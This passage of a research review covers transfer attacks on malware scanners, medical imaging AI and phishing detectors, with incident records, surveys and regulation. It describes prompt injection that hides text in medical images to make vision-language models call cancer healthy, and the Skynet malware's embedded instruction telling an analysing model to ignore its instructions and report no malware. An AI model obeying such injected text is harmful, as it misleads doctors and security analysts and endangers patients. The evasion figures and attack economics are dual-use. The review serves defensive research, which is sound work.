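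The check that altered malware still worked covered only 48 files. With the most successful attack, 44 of the 48 still worked. In the main test, 84% of the files evaded the product. If the same share of these still worked, about 77% of all the files in that test would both evade the product and work, but a sample of 48 gives only a rough estimate.

The researchers could retest seven of the products after seven months of updates. The surrogates' average agreement fell only from 97.5% to 95.9%, and the evasion rate of the most successful attack fell by about 7 percentage points. The largest drop, for Windows Defender, was 16 points. This decline is slower than the temporal drift in the Android experiments. But the researchers ran the products in isolation and had not released the altered files, so the vendors had little opportunity to write signatures for them. In a real campaign, vendors could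 use the first victims' files to write signatures.

The paper records no response from the vendors. *Signature Knowledge Shielding* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, proposes adding decoy signatures to a scanner as a defence. The decoys match files approximately instead of exactly, so an attacker who probes the scanner with altered files sees many confusing changes of verdict. The original signatures still work as before. In tests on ClamAV, the decoys multiplied the average number of queries an attacker needed by up to 283, and wrongly flagged an additional 0.09% of harmless files.

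The earlier study needed about two seconds of probing per file. With 283 times as many queries, each taking equally long, that would rise to about nine minutes. An attacker with one file to disguise could easily wait that long, but probing 100,000 files to train a surrogate would take one computer well over a year. The defence therefore hinders surrogate training more than it hinders an attack on a single file. Nobody has tested the defence on a commercial product yet.

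### Other tests on commercial engines

Several studies have built attacks on a public malware model and then submitted the results to VirusTotal. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, did this on a large scale with five existing attack programs. Of the malicious files that the public 2018 EMBER model had detected, they disguised 98.4% in one collection and 92.2% in another. Some engines on VirusTotal missed many of these files, but most of the ten leading products that Košťál and Jureček selected resisted well.

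The EMBER model was a poor surrogate by 2026. It detected only 42.1% of the unaltered malware in the first collection, while a newer version trained on files from 2023 and 2024 detected 97.6% and was harder to fool. Attack programs aimed at other models did better against commercial engines than those aimed at EMBER. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still worked. They warn that vendors may configure their engines differently on VirusTotal than on customers' computers, for example by leaving out cloud-based dynamic analysis.

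Training an attack on a poor surrogate can work worse than using no surrogate. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023), an attack trained to fool EMBER succeeded on 53.8% of files against EMBER, but on an average of only 2.3% against leading antivirus products. A version that chose its changes at random did better against every product, averaging 11.7% and ranging from 2.2% to 34.5%. Training on a surrogate did help in the Android experiments by McFadden and colleagues, but their attacker could also query the target.

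In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) report a more successful transfer. They made ten malware files resemble a particular kind of harmless software, such as office programs, and the number of VirusTotal engines that flagged the files fell by 54.5% on average. Besides coming from a small sample, this figure is not the probability of evading a given customer's scanner, because the engines that missed the files may be ones that few people use.

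*BypassGym* (2026), which tested five AI models as attackers against commercial security products without using surrogates, also found that some products were much harder to evade than others. An average over many engines is therefore a poor predictor of the result for any one of them.

### Attacks on a complete pipeline

Outsiders can't see which component of a commercial product stopped a file, so Ponte and colleagues built their own scanner with 236 public signatures, a static model and a dynamic model. They altered 700 malicious files under four assumptions about how much the attacker knew. The least informed attacker had only a public surrogate for the static model, while the best informed had the signatures and the static model itself.

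In the most thorough version of the scanner, the signatures alone stopped about 75% of attacks, whether the attacker had only the surrogate or had white-box access to the real static model but didn't know about the signatures. Once the attacker knew the signatures and could avoid triggering them, the signatures stopped only about 25%.

The thorough version took at least four seconds per file on average, because nearly every benign file went through dynamic analysis. Ponte and colleagues made other versions about ten times faster by accepting the static model's verdict whenever its confidence was high. The version that was fastest to train still detected about 96% of ordinary malware with a 1% false-alarm rate. But under attack, files that fooled the static model often bypassed the dynamic check. The dynamic model in this version was also trained on only 3,373 records of program behaviour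 instead of 67,611, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. Gmail makes a similar compromise by using Magika, a lightweight model, to choose which computationally intensive scanner to run on a file.

The 75% may overstate how well the signatures work. Ponte and colleagues collected them in April 2025, but the malware dated from 2022, so analysts had had three years to write signatures for it. New malware would match fewer of them. None of the attacks targeted the dynamic model or used the complete scanner's output to improve, and Ponte and colleagues expect that an attacker who did either would get more files past the scanner.

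## Tests in hospitals and on clinical products

Researchers can buy an antivirus product and attack it in private, but medical AI products are much harder to obtain. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 devices that use AI, yet no published study appears to have tried a transfer attack on any of them.

*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review of attacks on eye-imaging models, gives some of the reasons why the research team did not test attacks on commercial products. The team had used several commercial models in earlier work and repeatedly proposed joint tests to their owners, saying that a successful attack would show how to improve the product and would not discredit it. No company agreed. The team could have sent altered photographs through the products' ordinary interfaces, but this would have been expensive, the companies might have noticed a dozen photographs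 that looked identical, and the team could not have published the results.

The lack of tests is therefore not evidence that the products would resist an attack. The closest experiment to a transfer test on a commercial system is by Ghosh and colleagues, whose altered scans partly misled GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are general-purpose models, not medical devices. Two other studies came closer to hospital practice, but neither used a surrogate model.

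### Fake tumours in CT scans

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, ran two separate experiments, one on access to scans and one on the effect of altering them.

In the first test, researchers had a hospital's permission to try to break into its radiology network. They entered at night, after the cleaning staff had opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to connect a small hidden computer between a CT scanner and the network. They then scanned a medical dummy and were able to read the images in transit. The scanner sent two copies, one of them over a connection that should have been encrypted but wasn't. Within ten minutes, the researchers had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The hospital's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

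The second experiment used public scans and took place outside the hospital. Mirsky and colleagues trained two image generators on a free collection of 888 lung scans. One filled a gap in a scan with a cancerous-looking nodule, and the other filled it with healthy-looking tissue. Three radiologists then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had added cancer to 30 of them and removed it from another 30.

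The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of scans with added nodules. They missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of scans from which the researchers had removed it, according to the detailed results, though the paper's summary gives 94%. A computer model that had won a $1 million lung cancer competition in 2017 found cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans with cancer removed. Mirsky and colleagues then warned the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer and 87% of those with removed cancer.

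CT-GAN changes what the scan shows, so this was not a transfer attack. Even a perfect classifier would report the fake tumour, so the attacker needs no surrogate or knowledge of the victim model. Adversarial training against small perturbations probably would not help.

Bortsova and colleagues consider this kind of manipulation less likely than adversarial noise, because realistic fakes are hard to make and may require large training sets. The CT-GAN results weaken that argument, at least for lung nodules. But the scans in the reader test came from the same public collection as the generators' training data, and fakes might look less convincing among images from another hospital's scanner. Nobody in either experiment altered a scan that was being used to diagnose a real patient.

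A later study of mammograms, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, also used generated images. According to DOTmed, the model misclassified 42 of 44 cancer images that the researchers had made to look healthy, but only 209 of 319 healthy images that they had made to look cancerous. Overall, it misclassified 69.1% of the fakes. Five radiologists who reviewed the images were between 29% and 71% accurate.

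### Hidden instructions

A vision-language model can read text inside an image and may follow it as if it came from the user. An attack that uses such text is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack with images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. The images were CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and microscope slides.

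In 594 attacks, the researchers told commercial models to describe the organ but call it healthy. They put the instruction in the typed request, in the image itself or in an image sent just before it. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 35% | 70% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 17% | 57% |
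| **GPT-4o** | 22% | 89% |
| **Reka Core** | 41% | 92% |

These averages include instructions that any user would have seen. The test with dark grey text on a black background is more relevant to hidden attacks. GPT-4o and Reka Core were about as vulnerable to this text as to clearly visible text. Claude 3 Opus's miss rate fell from 69% with visible text to 14% with dark text. The dark text evidently had little effect on it, since 14% is below its miss rate without any attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate fell from 58% to 33%.

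Clusmann and colleagues also tried reminding the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first copy's answer. Neither defense helped with three of the models, but the ethical reminder reduced the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. All 18 patients had cancer, so the study could not measure whether hidden text can make a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

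In a follow-up on surgical video, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on 100 clips. False text displayed throughout the clip reduced the average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 50%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. The text could make the models miss bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. When the text imitated the device information that normally appears on a surgical screen, Gemini 2.5 Pro still recognised 93% of bleeding clips, compared with 77% for the more obvious text. This comparison used only ten clips, which the researchers ran repeatedly.

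Ghosh and colleagues had credited step-by-step reasoning with making some models more resistant to altered scans. The effect was less consistent in the surgical tests, where asking for such reasoning raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on attacked bleeding clips from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

Prompt injection can work in the no-query setting without any computation on a surrogate. The same injected sentence can work on models with different designs and training data, so data overlap and class overlap don't matter. But the victim must be able to read and follow instructions, which a conventional classifier that only grades retinal photographs can't do. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two studies therefore apply to general-purpose models that a hospital might adopt, not to the cleared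 products it already has.

The attacker also needs a way to alter the input. Clusmann and colleagues point out that many images reach hospitals from outside practices, sometimes on unprotected discs, and that a hospital using an external model has to send its images out. An attacker who can alter images at any of these points doesn't have to break into the hospital's own network.

### From the scanner to the doctor

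A scanner's workstation saves images in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and sends them to a central archive (PACS). Radiologists open the images from the archive, and diagnostic software can retrieve them too. An attacker who acts before the scan can change only what the scanner captures, for instance by putting an object in front of it. To add a perturbation computed for individual pixels, the attacker has to alter the image after the scan, while it is in transit, in storage or in the program that displays it.

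Nobody appears to have measured how much of such a perturbation survives the whole path in a working hospital, but the effect of some steps can be estimated. Storage probably preserves most of the perturbation. Mirsky and colleagues note that medical scans are usually not compressed, whereas compressing ordinary photographs can discard small changes.

Rounding pixel values is not much of an obstacle either. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that, after changes of only 0.004, classifiers labelled just 6.4% of MRI scans, 23.9% of mammograms and 25.6% of CT scans correctly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.004 is about one step in an image with 256 shades of grey and about 16 steps in one with 4,096, so either file can record the change. The accuracy figures show that the models were fragile, but they don't show how well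 an attack built on a surrogate would transfer.

Resizing can do more damage. Suppose software shrinks an X-ray from 2,016 pixels on each side to 224, so that each new pixel is the average of 81 old ones. If the attack moved those 81 pixels up or down by $\epsilon$ in no particular pattern, their average would typically change by only

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{81}} = \frac{\epsilon}{9}$$

Bortsova and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 1% of the range. After resizing, that change would shrink to about 0.28 of a step on the 0–255 scale, and rounding to whole steps would erase it in most pixels. An attacker who knew the resizing method could avoid this loss by moving all 81 pixels in the same direction.

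The last check is the doctor, who can still see a tumour that a perturbation has made the software overlook, but is misled by a fake tumour added to the scan. Such a perturbation is therefore most useful to an attacker where software makes the decision alone or determines which scans a doctor sees first.

Doctors may also notice the tampering itself. In the CT-GAN test, only one radiologist gave any hint of suspicion before the warning, mentioning some noise in one scan. Mirsky and colleagues also made ten cruder fakes by automatically pasting real tumours into healthy scans. The same radiologist, who by then was looking for fakes, identified all ten but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Software for detecting altered photographs was little help. One method that looks for a camera's characteristic noise did not work on the altered CT scans without adaptation, because scanners change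 the noise when they reconstruct images.

A digital signature would reveal a tiny perturbation as readily as a fake tumour, provided that the receiving program checked it. The scanner would attach a code to each file, and the code would no longer match if anyone altered the file afterwards. DICOM already supports signatures, and Mirsky and colleagues call them the best way to detect their attack, but they had never seen a hospital archive use them.

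### Exposed image servers

Some attackers don't have to enter a hospital, because some medical imaging servers are exposed to the internet. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find 1,849 exposed DICOM servers and 842 exposed PACS servers. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation by the security company CybelAngel, which found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Anyone could open these images without hacking tools.

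These counts are old, and hospitals may have closed many of the servers since. They also measure whether outsiders could reach or read the images, not whether they could change them. But Mirsky and colleagues cite a demonstration by a researcher at the security company McAfee, who used weaknesses in web portals to view and modify a patient's scans.

Read access is useful for a transfer attack because the attacker could train a surrogate on the hospital's own images. The attacker would still need diagnoses to use as labels and a way to insert the altered image. An intruder who can do all this may have simpler options. For example, Mirsky and colleagues collected staff passwords that might have let them change a report directly.

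### What regulators ask of device makers

US law requires makers of "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet, to provide reasonable assurance that the devices are secure. FDA's more specific advice on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft and contains non-binding recommendations for companies seeking authorisation. The law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*, lists the AI risks that makers of cyber devices should address in their applications, including model evasion (the category that includes transfer attacks), poisoned training data, stolen models and declining performance.

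The FDA's published list for fiscal 2026 made finalising this draft a second-tier priority. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027. In the meantime, the agency seems to be asking more security questions specific to AI. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by another law firm, Hogan Lovells, describes a dramatic increase in such questions, even about products that never connect to the internet. Its examples concern data control, poisoning and access to personal information, not altered inputs.

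The rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess generative AI devices before and after they reach the market. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper and stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

EU legislation names adversarial examples. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act, as quoted in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, called for measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The Act adopted in 2024 kept this duty for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software that an outside body must assess under the EU's medical device rules. The clause doesn't specify which attacks a maker must test or what success rate is acceptable, so a maker could test with a weak surrogate model and report reassuring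 results.

The duty will also take longer to have an effect. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Wery (2026) writes in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* that the agreement behind the amendments postpones the timetable and removes double regulation. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mainly bought time.

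The EU's device rules require makers to consider information security but don't mention adversarial inputs. These rules may also change. The European Commission proposed a reform in December 2025, and Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, described it as still under debate in September 2026. RAPS reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee has approved a revised version that keeps most of the proposal.

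## Incident records and surveys of practitioners

Researchers carried out all of these tests on malware scanners and medical images, so evidence about whether criminals use transfer attacks has to come from incident reports, security companies' data and surveys. This evidence is hard to find because an investigator would have to establish that a real attacker altered an input, that the change fooled a classifier, and that the attacker developed the change on a surrogate. The surrogate stays on the attacker's computer, which investigators rarely get to examine.

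### Looking for gradients in real attacks

In July 2022, at a research seminar on machine-learning security, several people from industry told the academics that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence about this claim. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harms in all fields, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

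Apruzzese and colleagues then got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate a bank or another trusted site to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the company's detector was uncertain about 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades, but no sign that anyone had computed a gradient.

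This sample leaves out the attacks that worked best. A page counts as uncertain when its score is close to the decision boundary. If an attacker had moved a page far past the boundary, the detector would have scored it as clearly harmless, and no expert would have checked it. Apruzzese and colleagues released screenshots of only 100 evasive pages. Even if those were a random sample, finding no computed attack among them would be compatible with computed attacks making up as much as about 3% of evasive pages.

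*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) presents the same 9,000 pages as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since this paper also says that phishers rely on their knowledge of phishing and that their tricks may differ from the methods used on images. However, it says the pages evaded the detector, which is a stronger claim than saying the detector was uncertain.

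Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found mostly simple tricks in a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They collected about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023, tested seven detectors and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some phishers had removed the login form that a detector looks for, and others had imitated legitimate logos, changed a logo's colours or left it out. One page had "facebook" in capitals. The researchers also computed logo perturbations of their own, which transferred between detectors.

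Transfer attacks on these detectors were therefore possible, but many phishing pages evaded them without using one. The failures are weak evidence of the phishers' intentions, because the detectors came from research papers and the phishers were probably trying to evade other products, if any. A person inspecting a logo could also miss a small perturbation.

### Criminals and researchers in MITRE's catalogue

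MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems (MITRE, 2026). Since October 2025, it has rated each technique by the evidence for its use. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. The table gives the July 2026 ratings for four ways to make an adversarial input.

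| Technique | What the attacker uses | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box optimisation** | The victim model itself | Demonstrated |
| **Black-box optimisation** | The victim's answers to queries | Demonstrated |
| **Black-box transfer** | One or more surrogates | Demonstrated |
| **Manual modification** | Knowledge of the victim, or trial and error | Realized |

These ratings support the claim that real attackers guess, but a technique can be rated "realized" only after someone notices and reports an attack.

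MITRE also labels each case as an incident or an exercise, a distinction that is easy to miss in older lists. An early *Case Studies Page* described its cases as "real world attacks on production ML systems", but the attackers it named were average users, researchers and a red team (a group that attacks a system to test its defences).

Two of the ATLAS cases on malware resemble the laboratory studies. In one, which the website PromptRiskDB has reposted, researchers used a surrogate model to compute changes to malicious files, and most of the changed files evaded the target antimalware model. In the other, *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, a team at Palo Alto Networks studied a detector for the messages that malware exchanges with its operator. The team used similar data to build a surrogate for the company's production model, then attacked the surrogate. Researchers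 carried out both attacks, as they did the attacks on Gmail and Cylance.

The 2025 Skynet case, by contrast, involved an unknown attacker. Check Point Research found this malware after someone in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal. It contained a prompt injection telling any language model that analysed the file to ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware. MITRE lists the case as an incident, although the malware was an unfinished prototype and the injection failed on the models Check Point tried. The malware's author was evidently trying to evade AI-based detection, but used a written instruction instead of a surrogate model.

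Other collections are hard to use for this question because their reports contain too little detail. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier and new reports in a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because an organisation had not followed standard security practice. Published reports usually left out crucial information about the company and its AI system, so the researchers could not thoroughly investigate the attackers' motives. *Position* (2024), a paper on how to report such incidents, includes bypassed malware detectors among the attacks on real systems. But a bypass need not involve transfer, as the Cylance researchers showed by studying the product's own model.

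### How much access outsiders have

Surveys can measure how many organisations give attackers the access that research papers assume. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked people who work with AI in industry 43 questions. They recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online groups from April to July 2023 and received 271 responses, 70 of them incomplete. About 42 respondents worked in healthcare and 37 in cybersecurity. Most respondents were in Europe or North America, and just over half had models in production.

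Few respondents fit the usual laboratory assumption that the attacker has the victim's training data. Outsiders could access this data according to 6.6% of respondents, while 71.6% said they could not. An attacker might still be able to collect many of the same examples, because 17.4% of those who kept their final training set private had taken more than half of it from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models made by others, which matters for transfer because attacks in the experiments on eye photographs worked much better when the surrogate and victim had started from the same public network.

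Grosse and colleagues found that white-box attacks were possible on 4.1% of their respondents' systems. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but did not give them the model. The researchers also asked how many queries an outsider could make and compared the answers with the number that 11 published query attacks needed.

| Queries an outsider can make | Share of respondents | Published attacks that needed this many |
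|---|---|---|
| **None** | 36.5% | – |
| **Fewer than 100** | 15.5% | 2 |
| **100 to 1,000** | 4.8% | 8 |
| **1,000 to 100,000** | 7.4% | 1 |
| **More than 100,000** | 1.1% | 0 |
| **Unlimited** | 15.6% | – |
| **No answer** | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a range of query counts that is rare in practice. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, which adds another 24.1% of respondents. The figures are also approximate, since the paper gives the share of systems that outsiders can't query as 36.5% in one place and 48.1% in another.

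For 7.4% of respondents, outsiders could submit inputs but could not see the model, its training data or its outputs, which is the strictest form of the no-query setting. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on such attacks, particularly on transfer between data sets and not only between models. Richards and colleagues had begun such work with experiments on data and class overlap.

The survey probably understates what some attackers can do. These results describe access open to anybody, while the questionnaire treated employees and clients as a separate group. A malware author who buys an antivirus product is a client of its vendor, and a hospital that runs a diagnostic product on its own images is a client too. Respondents could also report only the kinds of access they knew about. Grosse and colleagues did not compare industries, so the percentages can't be used as estimates for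 hospitals or antivirus companies.

### Cheaper ways to reach the same goal

Many practitioners have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. Apruzzese and colleagues report that some, when asked whether they secure their models, answered "Why do so?" The researchers explain this in economic terms: criminals choose the cheapest method that works, and companies defend against the attacks they consider most likely.

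Running PGD on a surrogate takes few resources. According to a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common mark. Research papers rarely measure the resources such work takes. Among 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found three that gave a cost in money and none that counted people's time.

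In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal whose pages will be online for only a few days may prefer the faster method even if it needs twice as many queries.

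Evading one model may also achieve little. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, and the first ones are designed to block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which layer stopped a message or whether machine learning was involved. A surrogate for the last layer would help little against the other three.

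Suppose a criminal can repackage a malicious file by hand for $50, with a 20% chance of evading the scanner. That averages $250 per success. Building a surrogate costs $5,000, after which each altered file costs $10 and has a 40% chance, or $25 per success. The surrogate is cheaper overall only if the criminal gets at least 23 files past the scanner before the vendor's updates make it useless. A large criminal group might manage this, but someone who needs to get only one file through would have no reason to build one.

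New malware can take even less effort because it may need no disguise. The Android experiments by McFadden and colleagues showed that a detector that nobody updates can miss most new malware even when no one attacks the detector. Even intelligence services use simple methods to get in. According to MITRE, the Russian state group APT28 began its 2025 LAMEHUG campaign against Ukraine by sending phishing emails from a compromised government account. The malware was in an archive named to look like a PDF.

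People committing medical fraud also have simpler methods than adversarial examples, such as submitting false billing codes or photographs of other patients. An intruder in a hospital's network could use a stolen password to change a report, or add a fake tumour to a scan like those in the CT-GAN study, instead of computing a perturbation.

Attackers can try to fool a model without using a surrogate. For network intrusion detection systems, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes blind changes as the most practical attack, because they require no queries or knowledge of the model. Nasr and colleagues likewise accept that an attacker on Gmail's file-type model might try random changes and keep the best ones, without computing gradients. This is consistent with the Android tests, where random additions often fooled the detectors.

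### Attacks that leave no record

The cost argument explains why transfer attacks might be rare, but incident records can't confirm that they are, because a vendor usually has no reason to re-examine an altered file that its scanner labeled benign. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this problem, comparing proof that no attacker uses gradients to a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for an impossible proof. Their poster ends with the remark that real attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

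Successful attacks often become known only because a victim notices something. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied ten months of phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies. The companies knew about these messages because recipients had reported them. An altered X-ray is harder to recognise than a suspicious email, because a patient can't see the changed pixels and a doctor who disagrees with the software will probably assume that it made an ordinary mistake.

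Practitioners' impressions don't fill this gap. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers formed a bell curve around 50, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use. In an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), practitioners' reasons for considering a threat irrelevant included never having encountered it and thinking other threats more likely. The first reason is weak evidence, because a practitioner might not recognise an attack. Practitioners do notice some attacks, however, since Grosse and colleagues note that the earlier survey also received some reports of real evasion attacks.

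Attacks could go undetected, but that possibility is not evidence that they happen, and some attackers could hide more easily than others. A criminal who sends malware to thousands of computers leaves files that vendors can collect once victims notice the damage. If many of those files had contained changes computed to fool a classifier, someone would probably have become suspicious. A spy who attacks one organisation, or a clinic that alters a few images, could stay undetected much longer.

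Even with a recovered file, investigators may not be able to tell how the attacker chose the changes, since content copied from a harmless program looks much the same whether a person or an algorithm selected it. Apruzzese and colleagues want more research on identifying adversarial examples after an attack. Bortsova and colleagues' shuffled-noise control suggests one approach for images. If an altered scan fools several models but no longer does so when an investigator shuffles the changes, somebody probably computed those changes. The investigator would need the original scan to identify them.

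### Whether AI agents change the costs

Attackers already use AI in other ways. The LAMEHUG malware used a language model to write commands while running on infected computers, which may have made it harder to detect. In October 2026, MITRE announced that it had added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK, its general catalogue of cyberattacks (*Updates*, 2026). The BypassGym tests provide experimental evidence that AI models can attack security products, but the models in those tests worked without surrogates. None of this shows that a criminal has used an AI agent to build a surrogate.

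Agents will probably make surrogates cheaper, because collecting public data, training a classifier and running a published attack is mostly routine programming. In the example above, cutting the cost of building a surrogate from $5,000 to $500 would make the surrogate pay off from the third success instead of the 23rd. But agents can also write new malware, repackage old files and compose phishing emails. If they made every step in the example ten times cheaper, the surrogate would again pay off only from the 23rd success.

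## Which threat models fit each setting

Transfer experiments differ in what the attacker knows, can try and can change, and real attackers differ in the same ways. Five attacker profiles, three for clinical models and two for malware scanners, illustrate most of this range. They are composites because the incident records contain no confirmed case of a criminal using a transfer attack.

### Attackers of clinical models

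| | Patient with one attempt | Billing insider | Intruder in a hospital network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | A higher pain grade, and with it an opioid prescription | An insurer's approval for treatment the patient doesn't need | A wrong diagnosis for one patient, or disruption of a whole department |
| **Data** | Public pictures of faces | The clinic's own images and diagnoses | The hospital's image archive and reports |
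| **Labels** | A guess | Mostly clear from the insurer's payment rules | Visible in stored results |
| **Feedback** | Almost none | Approval or rejection, after a delay | Possibly the software's output for every scan |
| **Number of tries** | One | Perhaps hundreds | Many, until somebody notices |
| **Allowed changes** | What a camera can see, unless the hospital accepts patients' own pictures | Any pixel, if the change survives the insurer's processing | Any pixel, or the whole content of the scan |
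| **Cost of failure** | A refusal, perhaps with a note in the medical record | A rejected claim, or an audit and prosecution | Loss of access and a criminal investigation |

The laboratory design closest to the patient's situation is the one by Richards and colleagues in which the two models share few classes and no images. Even this design overstates how often an attack would help the patient, because it counts any wrong label as a success. If two of the hospital model's five labels are severe, and an attack moves a "moderate pain" face to one of the other four labels at random, only half of the successful attacks would help the patient.

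The billing insider resembles the attacker in Bortsova and colleagues' tests who trains a model on the same kind of images from other patients. Those attacks were weaker than ones built on the victim's own images, but they still did considerable damage when the architectures matched. A real insider could also learn from rejected claims or from a copy of the insurer's product.

The usual laboratory assumption, that the attacker has the victim's training data, best fits the intruder. An intruder who also finds the model can run a white-box attack, but may have no reason to. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, call white-box evasion impractical, partly because altering a scan unnoticed takes considerably more effort than altering the patient's record. Bortsova and colleagues point out, however, that altered images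 could be harder to detect than false diagnosis codes. A saboteur who needs one wrong diagnosis would probably alter the record, while a clinic that plans to commit fraud for years might accept the extra work of altering images to avoid detection.

### Attackers of malware scanners

| | Malware author with a bought product | Sender facing a cloud scanner |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | A "benign" verdict on a malicious file | Delivery of a malicious attachment |
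| **Data** | Public malware and a smaller choice of benign files | The same, plus any model the provider has published |
| **Labels** | "Malicious" and "benign" | "Malicious" and "benign", and possibly a list of file types |
| **Feedback** | The product's verdict on any file | Whether a message reaches the attacker's own second account |
| **Number of tries** | Unlimited in private | Limited, because the provider sees every one |
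| **Allowed changes** | Any that leave the program working | The same, and the recipient must be able to open the file |
| **Cost of failure** | Almost nothing in private; a new signature if the vendor gets the file | A blocked account, and a copy of the file in the provider's hands |

Yang and colleagues tested 11 antivirus products with millions of queries, which comes closest to what a patient and well-equipped malware author could do. McFadden and colleagues used 20 tries in their Android experiments, which suits a malware author with less time.

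The Gmail study by Nasr and colleagues has the design closest to the sender's situation. Its attacker could train close copies of the private model but did not have the model's parameters.

Cloud services can also reveal more than their owners intend. Raff and colleagues describe an attack on a Proofpoint spam filter, which added metadata to the emails it handled. Outsiders used the metadata to build a copy of the filter, then carried out a transfer attack on the real one. The filter's owner could easily have assumed that senders got no feedback.

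### One try or twenty

The number of tries can matter more than the quality of the surrogate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 98.8% chance of succeeding at least once. At 3.4% per attempt, the chance is still about 50%.

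But attempts are often not independent. If a criminal sends the same file to 20 computers with the same scanner and settings, all 20 scans give the same result, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds stays at 20%.

Many cases lie in between. Suppose a clinic's attack has a 40% chance per image of fooling one kind of classifier and no chance of fooling another. The two kinds are equally common, and the clinic doesn't know which one its insurer uses. A single attempt has a 20% chance of success, but 20 attempts raise the chance of at least one success only to about 50%, because half of the insurers use the kind the attack can't fool.

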